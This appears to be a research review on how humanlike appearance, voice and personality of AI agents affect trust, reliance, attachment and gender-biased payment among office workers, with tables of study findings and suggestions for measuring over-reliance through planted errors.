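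How human an agent seems may matter more than trust in whether people want to use it. *The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots* describes an experiment from March 2023 in which American adults watched a one-minute video of a tax adviser. Some saw a real woman, and others saw a realistic avatar that introduced itself as a "digital worker". They then imagined that they had lost $60,000 on shares and needed help with their tax return. Among the 781 people in the analysis, how human the adviser seemed influenced whether they intended to hire her more than trust did.

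However, the humanness questions were about whether the adviser seemed happy, humorous, caring, energetic, lively and authentic, and none were about her face or body. The result suggests that people would rather hire an adviser who seems lively and caring, which a good script and voice might achieve without a more realistic face. All the ratings came from one questionnaire, so people who simply liked the adviser may have scored her highly on everything.

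The experiment measured distrust separately from trust. Distrust had almost no bearing on the intention to hire, but it strongly predicted how embarrassed people expected to feel discussing their taxes. This is another reason for teams testing an avatar to report the two scores separately.

### Reliance

Carter and colleagues give a reason why looks should matter less to reliance than to first impressions. In their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, trust is how closely the reliability a person expects from a system matches the reliability they experience. The person predicts how the system will perform under certain conditions, then compares the prediction with what it does. If the system meets the expectation, the person becomes more confident in the next prediction. If it doesn't, they become less confident and revise the expectation.

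Well-calibrated trust therefore means knowing when a system is likely to fail as well as how often. The model implies that a humanlike feature will improve calibration only if it conveys information about the situation that helps people foresee errors. A face that looks the same whether the agent is right or wrong doesn't do this. It may raise expectations at first, but the effect should fade as people see the agent make mistakes.

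To test the model, Carter and colleagues had undergraduates identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from an automated system called SAM. SAM proposed each ship's type (warship or merchant vessel) and one of eight headings, and the student accepted the advice or entered a different answer. SAM was right about half of the 96 ships. It was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. The students knew that it was less accurate in poor visibility, and they got feedback after every ship.

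The researchers varied SAM's picture and voice. Some students saw a humanoid robot and others saw a camera lens. A separate group of 50 people had chosen the robot from ten as the one that looked most competent and trustworthy. SAM spoke in a monotone, with intonation that rose and fell at random, or with informative intonation, which fell on the parts of the answer that were right and rose, as in a question, on the part that was wrong.

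Among the 93 students in the analysis, it made no detectable difference whether the picture showed a robot or a lens. Average reported trust was 4.93 with both. Students' ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was 3.06 with the robot and 2.87 with the lens, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by 3.7 to 1.

The voice greatly improved the students' discrimination, but only when its intonation carried information. Discrimination was 4.54 with informative intonation, compared with 2.06 with the monotone and 2.16 with random intonation. The students rated random intonation as more humanlike than the monotone, so sounding human was not enough to help them. With the informative voice, discrimination also improved between the first ships and the last.

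Students who reported more trust in the informative voice were also better at telling right advice from wrong (correlation 0.57), but with random intonation the correlation was zero. A trust questionnaire may therefore be a better indicator of how well people use an agent when the agent gives them something to base their trust on.

The experiment supports the claim about information better than the claim about looks. The students did not see the robot as more human than the lens, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of a realistic human face. The informative voice was also an ideal case, because it signalled every error without false alarms and the students had practised interpreting it. An AI agent does not always detect its own errors, and one that sounded confident when it was wrong would mislead people.

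Much other evidence fits the model. Carter and colleagues cite experiments in which humanlike features had no effect on how people used a simulated bomb disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes or an industrial robot. In an investment game with six levels of facial realism, players preferred the more realistic faces but entrusted them with no more money. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a study by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more humanlike adviser, but whether they acted on its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. One of the newer studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed found that a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance didn't change trusting behaviour either.

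Some studies, however, found that a system's appearance affected how much people trusted or relied on it. In one study that Carter and colleagues cite, younger adults relied more on a medical phone app when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor, but older adults did not. In experiments by Mathur and Reichling, which Alipour and colleagues single out as perhaps the strongest in their review, the amount of money people entrusted to a robot depended on its face.

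The second result is consistent with the model, because Mathur and Reichling's participants saw only pictures, with no record of performance, and people judge by looks when they have little else to go on. The periscope task gave students feedback on 96 decisions in about half an hour, whereas an office agent's wrong forecast may not be discovered for months, so a first impression based on a face could last much longer in an office than in this laboratory.

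A face could also affect reliance by drawing attention away from the advice. In the Shenzhen experiment, students looked at the human face for about three times as long as at the icon, adjusted for the size of each area on the screen. They spent 13% less time on the conversation beside the human face than beside the icon, and their gaze settled on it about a third less often. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that people scrutinise the text more when the agent's appearance gives them little information. This remains a hypothesis, because people who read for longer may not read more carefully, and the students had no errors to catch. A team could test it with planted errors.

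If a team wants a figure, the periscope experiment suggests that it should convey information. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which a cartoon character shrugged when a partly automated car was uncertain. With the character, people reported more trust, calibrated it better and responded faster. A shrug doesn't require a realistic face, and the model predicts that any other clear signal of likely error would also help, including a sentence in a text window. An avatar that nods with the same assurance at every answer doesn't help people calibrate their trust.

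### When a human appearance backfires

In 1970 Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to artificial figures as the figures look more human, until they look almost human and the warmth gives way to unease. The warmth returns only when a figure is nearly indistinguishable from a person. This dip is known as the uncanny valley. The evidence for it is mixed, partly because researchers often measure it poorly. A proper test needs at least three levels of human likeness, preferably five, with separate ratings of how human and how eerie each figure seems. A figure can also be eerie for reasons unrelated to human likeness, such as looking ill or dead.

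Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of eerie agents, of which 41 tested whether the eeriness affected trust or something close to it, such as perceived competence or willingness to buy. Seventeen found a direct effect, 24 found an effect that depended on or worked through another factor, and ten found none, with some studies in more than one group. The counts don't measure how much trust was lost. They also can't be used to estimate how often avatars are eerie, because the reviewers looked for studies whose agents plausibly fell into the uncanny valley.

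In Mathur and Reichling's main experiment, people saw a robot's face and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to it. The amounts followed the uncanny valley, with less money going to the almost human faces that people liked least. The pattern held whether the robot's expression was positive or negative.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the robot's job and the viewer's age. Jung and colleagues had 505 people judge five robots of increasing human likeness, either as hotel receptionists or as tutors. Trust dipped in both roles, but less for the tutor, whose job demands more expertise. Tu and colleagues showed robot faces to 255 people aged 18 to 87. Young and middle-aged adults lost trust when robots looked nearly human, while people over 60 trusted robots more the more human they looked.

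An agent can also be eerie without making people less willing to follow its advice. Dai and MacDorman had 441 people take part in a consultation with a virtual doctor in one of five visual styles, from a cartoon to a real person. A 3D animation was the eeriest, but eeriness had no significant effect on how competent the doctor seemed or on whether people intended to follow the advice. A friendly and attentive manner made the doctor seem warmer, and therefore more competent. This suggests that an office agent would benefit more from responding better to a worried colleague than from having more lifelike skin.

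Unease about a humanlike avatar may also fade with acquaintance. Paetzel and Castellano gave a robot a blended face that was meant to look uncanny, and 48 people rated it at first sight, after it introduced itself, and after they had played a game with it. Their discomfort fell once the robot had introduced itself, and they rated it as more competent after the game.

People's reactions to an avatar also depend on how it moves and what display it appears on, so a still picture is a poor basis for choosing one. Bae and colleagues compared ordinary photorealistic figures with newer hyper-realistic ones. The newer figures no longer looked eerie, but their behavior still fell short of convincingly human. In a study by Mal and colleagues, realistic figures seemed eerier than abstract ones on a flat screen but not in virtual reality, where people trusted the realistic figures more. An avatar that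 works well in a headset may therefore seem eerie in a video call.

Most of this evidence concerns first impressions. In 42 of the 53 studies, people only looked at pictures or videos, or read transcripts. None measured trust through behaviour while people interacted with an agent in real time. Only two studies drew participants from two countries, one from France and Japan and the other from Australia and Denmark.

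One explanation of the uncanny valley is that inconsistency causes unease, for instance when a lifelike face has artificial eyes. Alipour and colleagues cite strong support for this as an account of eeriness, but it is less clear that inconsistency reduces trust. Haresamudram and colleagues found no sign that a voice worked better with one body than with the other. Ouyang and colleagues argue that a human face with cold replies weakens trust because the agent "looks human but speaks like a machine". Their own ratings suggest that cold replies only reduce the human face's advantage, since the human face with neutral replies scored 5.07, well above the icon with empathic replies at 3.73.

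A mismatch between looks and ability is probably more serious. De Graaf and Malle, whom Alipour and colleagues cite, argue that very humanlike agents lead people to expect human abilities and then disappoint them. In an experiment by Stein and colleagues, people found an agent with a human body eerier when they believed a simple algorithm controlled it. They were as willing as other participants to use it again, but they had only watched videos of it and hadn't yet relied on its work. A realistic avatar that can't remember yesterday's meeting may disappoint a team more than a text window with the same fault.

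A mismatch can even help. In *Stakeholder engagement with AI service interactions*, Chong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a text-based financial coach called Penny. They varied her appearance (human or robotic), her style (emotional or purely functional) and the role they gave her (a servant who carried out tasks or a partner who worked with the customer). UNSW BusinessThink's *How businesses can leverage AI agents (without crossing the line)* reports that 600 American adults each talked to one version of Penny and then answered questions about it, including how much they would pay for the service.

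People had more confidence in a robotic-looking servant with an emotional style, although the researchers had expected a servant to do best with a robotic look and functional language. For Penny as a partner, the researchers recommend a human look and an emotional style. The university's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they are better treated as ideas to test than as rules. They suggest that an agent that handles routine tasks can benefit from considerate language while still looking like a machine.

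Chong and colleagues also describe a "reliance threshold". Customers who relied more on Penny expected better outcomes up to that threshold, but the benefits declined beyond it. Chong warns that customers who follow an agent too readily may stop considering whether its advice suits them, and then blame the company when things go wrong.

### Matching the appearance to the task

A text window is the best default for work in which errors have serious consequences. A face has not been shown to make decisions more accurate, and it may distract people from the advice. When errors do little harm and the main difficulty is getting people to try the agent, a stylised figure with considerate wording is a reasonable choice. The cartoon tested in Shenzhen raised trust by more than half as much as the human face did, and a clearly artificial figure is less likely to fall into the uncanny valley. The case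 for a realistic human figure is strongest where conversation is part of the service.

| Task and stakes | For a text window | For a stylised figure | For a realistic human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, contracts or medical facts; errors are costly | Attention stays on the content, and the agent can state its doubts in words. Patients in two small studies preferred text. | A gesture such as a shrug can signal doubt quickly, if the agent has a dependable measure of its own uncertainty. | Little. Higher reported trust is a risk here unless people also get better at spotting errors. |
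| Scheduling, summaries and other routine tasks; errors are cheap and easy to see | It is enough if people already use the agent. | Chong and colleagues found more confidence in a robotic servant with an emotional style. | Little. In a study that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, highly humanlike robots lost trust in mechanical tasks. |
| First contact with hesitant users; low stakes | Empathic wording raised trust even beside an abstract icon. | A cartoon face brought about 60% of the human face's gain in the ratings by Ouyang and colleagues. | It had the highest reported trust and intention to use, at least when people could compare. |
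| Coaching and other personal conversations; moderate stakes | It avoids the worries about privacy and authenticity that embodied agents raised in healthcare. | It can be warm without suggesting human abilities. | Chong and colleagues recommend a human look and an emotional style for an agent in the role of a partner. |
| Meetings in virtual reality; stakes vary | It suits figures and sources that people need to check. | It is a safer choice if the same avatar must also appear on flat screens. | People trusted realistic figures more than abstract ones in a headset, and found them no eerier. |

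## How attachment to a humanlike agent forms, and how to notice it

People can warm to a humanlike agent within half an hour, and a few weeks of personal conversation can make them feel attached even to an agent without a face. It is less clear whether these feelings make people check the agent's work less carefully, because the main studies of attachment did not give participants wrong advice and count how often they caught it.

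### Office workers with Johan and Johanna

*When AI Gets Personal* (van Zelderen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these feelings among office workers. The researchers visited companies in Switzerland and gave 20 white-collar employees a virtual reality headset that placed them in a digital office. A small window let them see their real keyboard and mouse. Each employee worked with three AI agents in random order to brainstorm improvements to organisational procedures, typed in solutions and gave an interview. Each session lasted about 30 minutes.

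The simplest agent was a text chatbot, a version of ChatGPT-3.5 limited to replies of 25 words or fewer. A desk robot with a roughly human shape spoke aloud but had no name. The most humanlike agent, called Johan or Johanna, also spoke aloud and began by introducing itself. It appeared as a realistic person in ordinary clothes, working at a laptop beside the employee. The robot and this avatar worked in much the same way, so differences in how people treated them mostly reflect the look, the name and the introduction. Comparisons with the chatbot are harder to interpret because it also lacked a voice.

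Van Zelderen and colleagues started with the four categories of emotion from Gkinko and Elbanna's multi-year study of employees using a company's text chatbot: connection, contentment, amusement and frustration. They looked for these emotions in the interviews and added labels where none fitted. When participants didn't name an emotion, the researchers inferred it from their wording using the Linguistic Category Model, which ranks descriptions by how abstract they are. "The robot dog barked at me" only describes an action, while "threatened me" implies an intention, "despised me" a state of mind, and "is aggressive" a lasting character. The more abstract the description, the more the speaker has anthropomorphised the machine. Three of the researchers labelled the material independently and settled their differences by discussion, ending with 314 codes.

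This method can identify kinds of reaction but doesn't reliably show how strong or common they are. The researchers counted verbs such as "helps" and "understands" as signs of connection, although people also say that a spellchecker helps them. They stopped at 20 interviews because the last few raised no new emotions. That is sensible for listing reactions, but 20 people are too few to estimate how many employees would share them.

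One of the new labels, relational assurance, covers familiarity, comfort and a sense of relatedness with the agent. The researchers took the term "assurance" from Yamagishi and Yamagishi, who defined it as expecting a partner to behave well for reasons other than the partner's goodwill. For example, a customer may feel assured with an unknown bank clerk because the bank's rules constrain the clerk. Johanna's human appearance and manner of speaking gave participants this feeling. One participant said that a face made the agent feel like a co-worker, whereas the desk robot was "more of a tool". Another said that Johanna was the same height and was also working on a computer.

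An agent can also feel familiar without a face. Many participants found the chatbot's text familiar because it resembled the AI tools they used every day, and some preferred it to talking with an avatar. Others found the human appearance of the avatar, Johanna, unsettling.

The other new label, perceived worthlessness, describes the feeling of having lost one's independence and become unnecessary because the agent does the work. The term comes from research on depression, so it sounds more clinical than what participants described. Many of them copied the agent's suggestions without much thought and then wondered why they were needed. People felt worse about themselves when the agent's answers were better. One said, "I felt useless. I felt uninvolved." Another was relieved not to have to do the thinking, but felt less fulfilled.

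*Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025), Cambridge Judge Business School's account of the study with comments from co-author Jochen Menges, says this loss of independence applies particularly to humanlike agents. The interviews give little support for that, because participants traced the feeling to an agent that could do the whole task, and an agent in a text window can do that too. Worry about one's job may also contribute. Rennes School of Business' *AI at work* describes two experiments by Atallah, Hudson and Chedrawi on AI-powered "virtual colleagues", and presents fear as central to employees' reactions.

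Participants also behaved differently towards the avatars, Johan and Johanna, than towards the desk robot. They turned to the avatar when they spoke, greeted it with a hello or a wave, and said "please" and "thank you" more often. With the robot, they mostly stared at the screen and gave orders that began "Tell me" or "Explain". The researchers observed this directly, but they entered the room only after the headset had blocked the participant's view of the room, so it is unlikely that people were being polite for an audience. Menges interprets the politeness as a sign of greater trust. If the threshold model of social influence is right, though, the politeness may be automatic and therefore weak evidence of trust.

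One participant also kept requests to the robot short and precise because it looked like a machine, but talked to Johanna as they would to a colleague and expected it to interpret what they wanted. The two agents understood questions about equally well, so Johanna's abilities didn't justify the expectation. In an office, an analyst who asks an avatar for "the usual figures" may get figures for the wrong quarter. Even if they catch the mistake, they have to ask again.

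When conversations went wrong, participants often excused the agent. One explained that Johan was "a bit confused", perhaps because the participant's own sentence had been rather long. The participant was describing a technical failure as a passing state of mind and taking some of the blame for it. The researchers call this implicit forgiveness and found it more often with Johan and Johanna than with the other agents.

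The human appearance also raised expectations that the agent couldn't meet. Participants looked for eye contact, gestures and facial expressions, and one felt that Johanna gave off an "I don't care" vibe because it was looking at its laptop. Slow replies made people impatient. Another participant was more frustrated with Johan than with the robot, "probably because of my expectation". Some stopped trying to engage with the agent. Menges cautions that faster and more capable AI may soon remove such mismatches. That seems likely for slow replies, but less likely for a figure that never looks up from its laptop.

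These mixed reactions are typical. Staegemann reviewed 18 publications on humanlike AI at work and found that such agents are neither clearly good nor clearly bad for employees, and that much depends on how the company implements them. The Swiss participants were new to agents of this kind, and many smiled or giggled when they first saw one. Their interviews show how people react to a new avatar, but half an hour is too short to show whether comfort grows into attachment.

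### Five weeks of personal conversation

A longer study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers assigned 89 of them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi and asked them to talk with their assigned agent about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. They could discuss stress at work, a difficult relationship or their health, or try to befriend the agent. The other 60, the baseline group, used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers balanced the groups for gender, mental health conditions and previous use of AI, and surveyed everyone each week.

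All the assigned conversations took place in text, without a face or a voice, so the study tests the effect of conversation but can't show what an avatar adds.

Chandra and colleagues estimated that effect by subtracting the baseline group's change from the active group's, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by answering the same questions every week.

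| Measure | Change in active group | Change in baseline group | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the agent | +60.8% | +27.8% | 33.0 (2.3 to 63.7) |
| Perceived empathy of the agent | +34.7% | +8.9% | 25.8 (10.8 to 40.8) |
| Dependence on AI, overall | +9.0% | +9.7% | −0.7 (−11.7 to 10.3) |
| Dependence on AI, "over-reliance" part | +15.3% | +10.3% | 5.0 (−11.7 to 21.7) |

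Attachment and perceived empathy rose more in the active group, but the study did not detect a larger rise in dependence. The percentage increases can make the feelings seem stronger than they were, because a move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% increase. On average, people disagreed that they felt attached to the agent (2.58 out of 5), but 36 of the 89 active users agreed by the end. One of them wrote about crying when it was time to say goodbye to ChatGPT.

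The empathy result is more reliable than the attachment result. The researchers compared 20 measures this way, so about one could look significant by chance, and the attachment result (p = 0.035) is weak enough to be that one. But a separate question at the end of the study supports the attachment result. Active users agreed more than the baseline group that they had developed an emotional attachment to AI, and this difference remained clear after correcting for multiple comparisons.

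The result on dependence doesn't rule out a sizeable increase in over-reliance, because the confidence interval for that part of the scale reaches 21.7 points. That part is also self-reported, so it misses any over-reliance that people don't notice.

In the study, people who came to see their agent as more humanlike tended to become more attached to it (correlation 0.43), though attachment could also make an agent seem more human. Of the 45 active users whose attachment grew, 21 denied that the attachment was emotional, citing the agent's unnatural style in a text-only interface, its limited emotional intelligence and the lack of shared experiences. A face and a natural voice might remove some of these obstacles, but nobody in the study tried an avatar.

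Attachment and dependence also developed differently in frequent users. Among people who already used AI more than once a week, attachment grew by 0.78 points less on the five-point scale than among less frequent users, but withdrawal symptoms, such as discomfort when they couldn't use AI, grew by 0.51 points more on a four-point scale. An analyst who uses an agent all day may therefore come to depend on it as a tool without feeling close to it.

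These people differ from an ordinary office team. The researchers recruited lonely people, more than half of the active group reported a mental health condition, and they were instructed to discuss their feelings. An agent that mainly tracks deadlines would probably produce weaker effects. But a team may use its agent for years, and the study has no data beyond five weeks.

### From comfort to weaker checking

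A humanlike appearance could plausibly make an agent feel familiar and comfortable to work with, which could make people more forgiving of its mistakes and then less careful about checking its work. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

The Swiss interviews provide direct but limited evidence that appearance affects comfort. The same people met both the robot and the human figure, and several said the face or body made the difference. However, the face made some of them uneasy.

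There is only indirect evidence that comfort leads to forgiveness. Both were more common with Johan and Johanna, but the study doesn't show that the participants who felt comfortable were the ones who forgave. In Gkinko and Elbanna's study, employees forgave a text chatbot because they saw it as still learning and felt responsible for its development. *Beyond human bonds* (Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in interviews with 12 users of Replika, an AI companion app. They acknowledged faults such as poor memory but didn't let them interfere much with the relationship.

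People who feel a bond with an agent can also be tolerant of it, but a human appearance does not guarantee tolerance. Van Zelderen and colleagues cite research by Yam and colleagues in which workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. A team may be more patient with an avatar that assists it than with one that assesses its work.

The last link, from forgiveness to weaker checking, is an inference. Forgiveness is not itself over-reliance, because people who forgive an error have noticed it, but they may learn nothing from it. In the model by Carter and colleagues, people calibrate their trust by revising their expectations after an error. An analyst who blames a wrong date on the agent's "confusion" or on a badly worded request has no reason to revise their expectations, and may not check the next date.

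Participants told van Zelderen and colleagues that they would double-check the agents' answers if they had more time, and some said they would do the same with a real person's answers. Yet many copied what the agents suggested. This doesn't establish over-reliance, because brainstorming has no single right answer and the researchers did not tie the copying to the human figure. Convenience explains the copying at least as well as attachment does, since participants who liked the text chatbot valued being able to copy and paste its answers.

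A team could tell these explanations apart by asking people about their attachment every few weeks and planting errors in the agent's work over the same period. If attachment weakens checking, people who grow more attached should start to miss more errors than colleagues who use the agent just as much but don't grow more attached. If only convenience matters, the two groups should miss about the same number.

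### The dispute over the word "attachment"

Psychologists disagree about whether bonds with AI count as attachment. In classic attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it when distressed, use it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffer when separated from it. Liking an agent or using it every day doesn't meet that standard.

A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo applied the strict definition to 12 studies of robots and chatbots, in a review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the team concluded people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They consider seeking reassurance from a chatbot an addiction only if people lose control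 over the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm.

The review is a useful check on loose language, but it can't settle whether true attachment occurs. Studies that didn't test whether people use a chatbot as a secure base can't show that they don't. The reviewers interpreted the studies without pooling their results statistically. They had lost the records of their original search, so they reconstructed the set of studies, and they don't claim it is complete.

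Other researchers use the terms "addiction" and "attachment" more readily. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit posts to distinguish addiction to escapist roleplay, to companions, and to "epistemic rabbit holes". Such posts can show that some people feel addicted, but not how common the problem is or whether a clinician would agree. Researchers at Waseda University and Harvard use attachment theory to explain how people bond with AI. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend* describes the Waseda work, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents the Harvard work.

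These bonds matter to the people who have them, whatever they are called. The Replika users Nikolajczyk and colleagues interviewed saw their companions as supportive and non-judgemental. As users disclosed more about themselves, the relationships deepened in stages like those of human relationships, but users benefited emotionally without expecting the exchange to be mutual. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Humanlike qualities attracted people to both products, which suggests that an agent sold as an assistant can appeal in some of the same ways as one sold as a companion.

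In a study reported by Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*, some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. This resembles the separation distress described in attachment theory. But grief over a loss is not an illness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of how people react when a companion changes or disappears, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

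Some alarming statistics about AI addiction need to be read with the definition of addiction in mind. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study by Huang and Huang in which people who anthropomorphised a chatbot and saw it as empathetic were more attached to it, and attachment in turn predicted addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a scoping review of problematic AI use, describes a study that defines AI addiction as an excessive attachment that is difficult to give up. If a study uses a definition like this, attachment will tend to predict addiction because it is part of the definition, and the link does not by itself show that a friendly avatar could lead staff to addiction.

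A manager doesn't need to resolve this dispute. Feeling a bond with an agent could affect how people treat its errors even if the bond meets no clinical standard, and the workplace evidence doesn't justify calling a colleague addicted. The strict definition is still useful because it gives managers observable behaviour to look for, such as turning to the agent when upset or being distressed when it is unavailable.

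### Scales for attachment and dependence

A team can start measuring attachment by asking people to rate one statement, such as "I feel attached to the agent", as Chandra and colleagues did every week. This is quick, but people may take "attached" to mean fond, accustomed or unable to cope without it. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a more precise measure, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. It separates emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard (treating AI with respect or moral consideration). Someone who always thanks the avatar might score high on regard alone. A high score for social substitution would matter more to a team, because it may mean that people have stopped asking each other for help.

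Dependence needs a separate scale, such as the one Chandra and colleagues used, which covers five symptoms: reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. Workplace scores need careful interpretation, because a person who dreads a day without the agent may just dislike doing tasks by hand that the agent usually does, such as formatting reports.

Closeness and dependence can rise together. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a survey of 123 Replika users. Those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. The respondents were recruited from social media groups for companion users, who are probably more committed than most. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, found that attachment could grow over five weeks without a detectable rise in dependence, so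 a team should not use a score for one as a measure of the other.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* also distinguishes between depending on what AI can do and being unable to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes. It offers this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome. A workplace can apply the distinction by giving the agent a new face, name and voice while keeping the same model and functions. People who depend only on the agent's abilities should adapt quickly, while those who remain upset have probably become attached to the old character. The team should announce the change beforehand so that people don't mistake it for a fault or a security problem.

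Surveys about attachment can also reveal private matters. For example, the survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* measures people's fear of rejection and asks whether they agree with statements like "I think AI is alive." Dolan reports that those who worried more about rejection in human relationships had more problematic AI use. An employer has no good reason to collect this information about named staff. Anonymous answers are enough to show whether attachment is growing in a team, and random codes can link those answers to the results of planted-error tests.

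### Signs that a manager or evaluator can observe

Attachment usually shows first in ordinary behaviour, which a manager can notice without a questionnaire. Some signs have more evidence behind them than others, and each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting, thanking or apologising to the agent | Good for greetings and thanks, which van Zelderen and colleagues observed with Johan and Johanna. They did not report participants apologising. | Habitual courtesy, or the novelty of a human figure |
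| Excusing or defending its errors | Moderate. Swiss participants made allowances, and so did users of a company chatbot and of Replika. | The request really was unclear, or the error was trivial |
| Giving it vaguer instructions | Limited. It rests on the Swiss interviews, in which people felt they had to be more precise with the robot. | The agent has shown that it can handle loose requests |
| Confiding in it about personal problems | Moderate for text. Active users in the study by Chandra and colleagues became more comfortable discussing stress and health with AI. | The researchers had asked them to do so |
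| No longer checking its work | Weak as a sign of attachment. Swiss participants copied answers, but no study has tied this to a bond. | Time pressure, convenience, or a task the agent nearly always gets right |
| Feeling superfluous | Limited. Van Zelderen and colleagues heard it in interviews, but as a result of handing over work. | Fear for one's job, or the loss of interesting tasks |
| Distress when the agent changes or disappears | Moderate for AI companions, as Boles reports. It is untested for avatars in office teams. | Annoyance at losing a useful function |

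Politeness is the easiest sign to see but a poor reason for concern. Guilt about ignoring the agent in a group discussion, for example, is more telling because it suggests that the person feels an obligation to it. Feeling superfluous calls for a different response from the other signs. A plainer avatar won't help someone who has too little left to do, and that person needs a more substantial part of the work back.

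Changes over time are more informative than isolated remarks. Suppose an analyst used to correct the agent's dates, but now tells colleagues that it "had a lot on" when a deadline turns out to be wrong. The manager can check whether the analyst still opens the agent's sources and edits its drafts before sending them. If the corrections have stopped, the manager can compare how much the analyst checks the agent with how much they check a text tool that is about as reliable. If they check the agent less, that would suggest that the avatar's appearance or personality plays a part, while checking both equally little would point to workload or habit.

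Only the decline in checking bears directly on over-reliance. Managers can measure it, whatever its cause, by planting errors in the agent's work and counting how many the team catches. If the team still catches nine out of ten, its manager has little reason to worry about people who wave at the avatar, but catching only three is a problem even if nobody is attached to the agent.

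## Choosing the avatar's gender, race and identity

A realistic human avatar always has an apparent gender, age and race, and people apply their existing expectations of women, men and ethnic groups to it. In the best-known workplace experiment, people gave a female avatar less money than a male one for the same work, although they reported trusting both about equally. Other experiments found no difference between male and female agents. The risk of bias is real enough that a team needs a reason for choosing a human identity, and a plainly artificial figure avoids much of that risk.

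### The money for Johan and Johanna

In October 2026, Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick and colleagues at the University of Zurich and SKEMA Business School published an experiment with 189 knowledge workers. The set-up resembled that of the 2025 interviews with Swiss office workers. Participants brainstormed in a virtual office with a text chatbot, a desk robot with no face or movement, and a humanlike colleague in turn, all running on the same OpenAI language model. The colleague was either Johan, who had a male voice and wore jeans and a T-shirt, or Johanna, who had a female voice and wore a skirt.

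Participants rated the agents and split up to four Swiss francs of real money per task between themselves and the agent. Boran (2026) reports the average payments in *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay* and notes that the researchers described the agent's share as funding for the AI's development, not as a wage. The researchers also interviewed 34 of the participants.

| Measure | Humanlike agents compared with the others | Johanna compared with Johan |
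|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Higher | No significant difference |
| Credit for the work | Higher | No significant difference |
| Money | Higher | Lower (CHF 2.54 against CHF 2.96) |

The comparison between kinds of agent agrees with most earlier research on appearance, but it measured money given up rather than ratings. People gave up more of their own money for an agent that was no more capable than the others. However, they had worked with several agents in one session, and being able to compare them probably enlarged the difference, as it did when students in Shenzhen rated a series of chatbot faces.

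Participants paid Johanna significantly less than Johan, and both women and men did so. However, the paper found "no significant differences in trust and credit" between the two, as quoted by Tilo (2026) in *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*. Euronews (2026) reports instead, in *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones*, that people tend to trust male agents more as well as pay them more. Euronews may have merged two separate findings, that people trusted humanlike agents more than the others and that they paid Johan more than Johanna. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that trust was exactly equal, but the study doesn't support the claim that people trusted Johan more.

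Johanna is widely reported to have received 10.25% less than Johan, but their average payments, 2.54 and 2.96 francs, imply a gap of about 14%. The 10.25% figure probably refers to the whole pot of four francs, of which Johan received about 74% and Johanna about 64%, a difference of roughly ten percentage points. Economists usually express a pay gap as a share of men's pay, which here gives the 14% figure.

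### What the gap can and can't show

The participants paid Johanna less even though they did not give her significantly less credit for the work. A team that asked its members only about trust and credit would not have noticed the lower payment.

It is less certain that Johanna's gender caused the gap. Participants also rated her as less humanlike than Johan, although the two had scored similarly in a pilot study. People paid the humanlike agents more than the desk robot, so they may have paid Johanna less because she seemed less human. Boran reports that the researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right. They point to research in which people perceived women as less than fully human. If that happened here, her lower rating would itself be a form of gender bias.

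One reason to doubt that last step is that people generally see female bots as more humanlike than male ones, as Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) note in their study of cooperation with gendered AI. Johanna's lower rating goes against that pattern, so it is more plausible that something about this particular figure, such as her voice, movements or clothes, seemed less natural.

The experiment can't settle the question because it had only one avatar of each gender. Adding participants wouldn't help, since they would all still be comparing the same female avatar with the same male one. Adjusting the payments statistically for how human each avatar seemed wouldn't be enough either. If people see women as less human, that adjustment would remove part of the bias it was meant to isolate. A better experiment would use perhaps ten male and ten female avatars, match their clothes and animation quality,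 and check whether the gap appears across most of the pairs.

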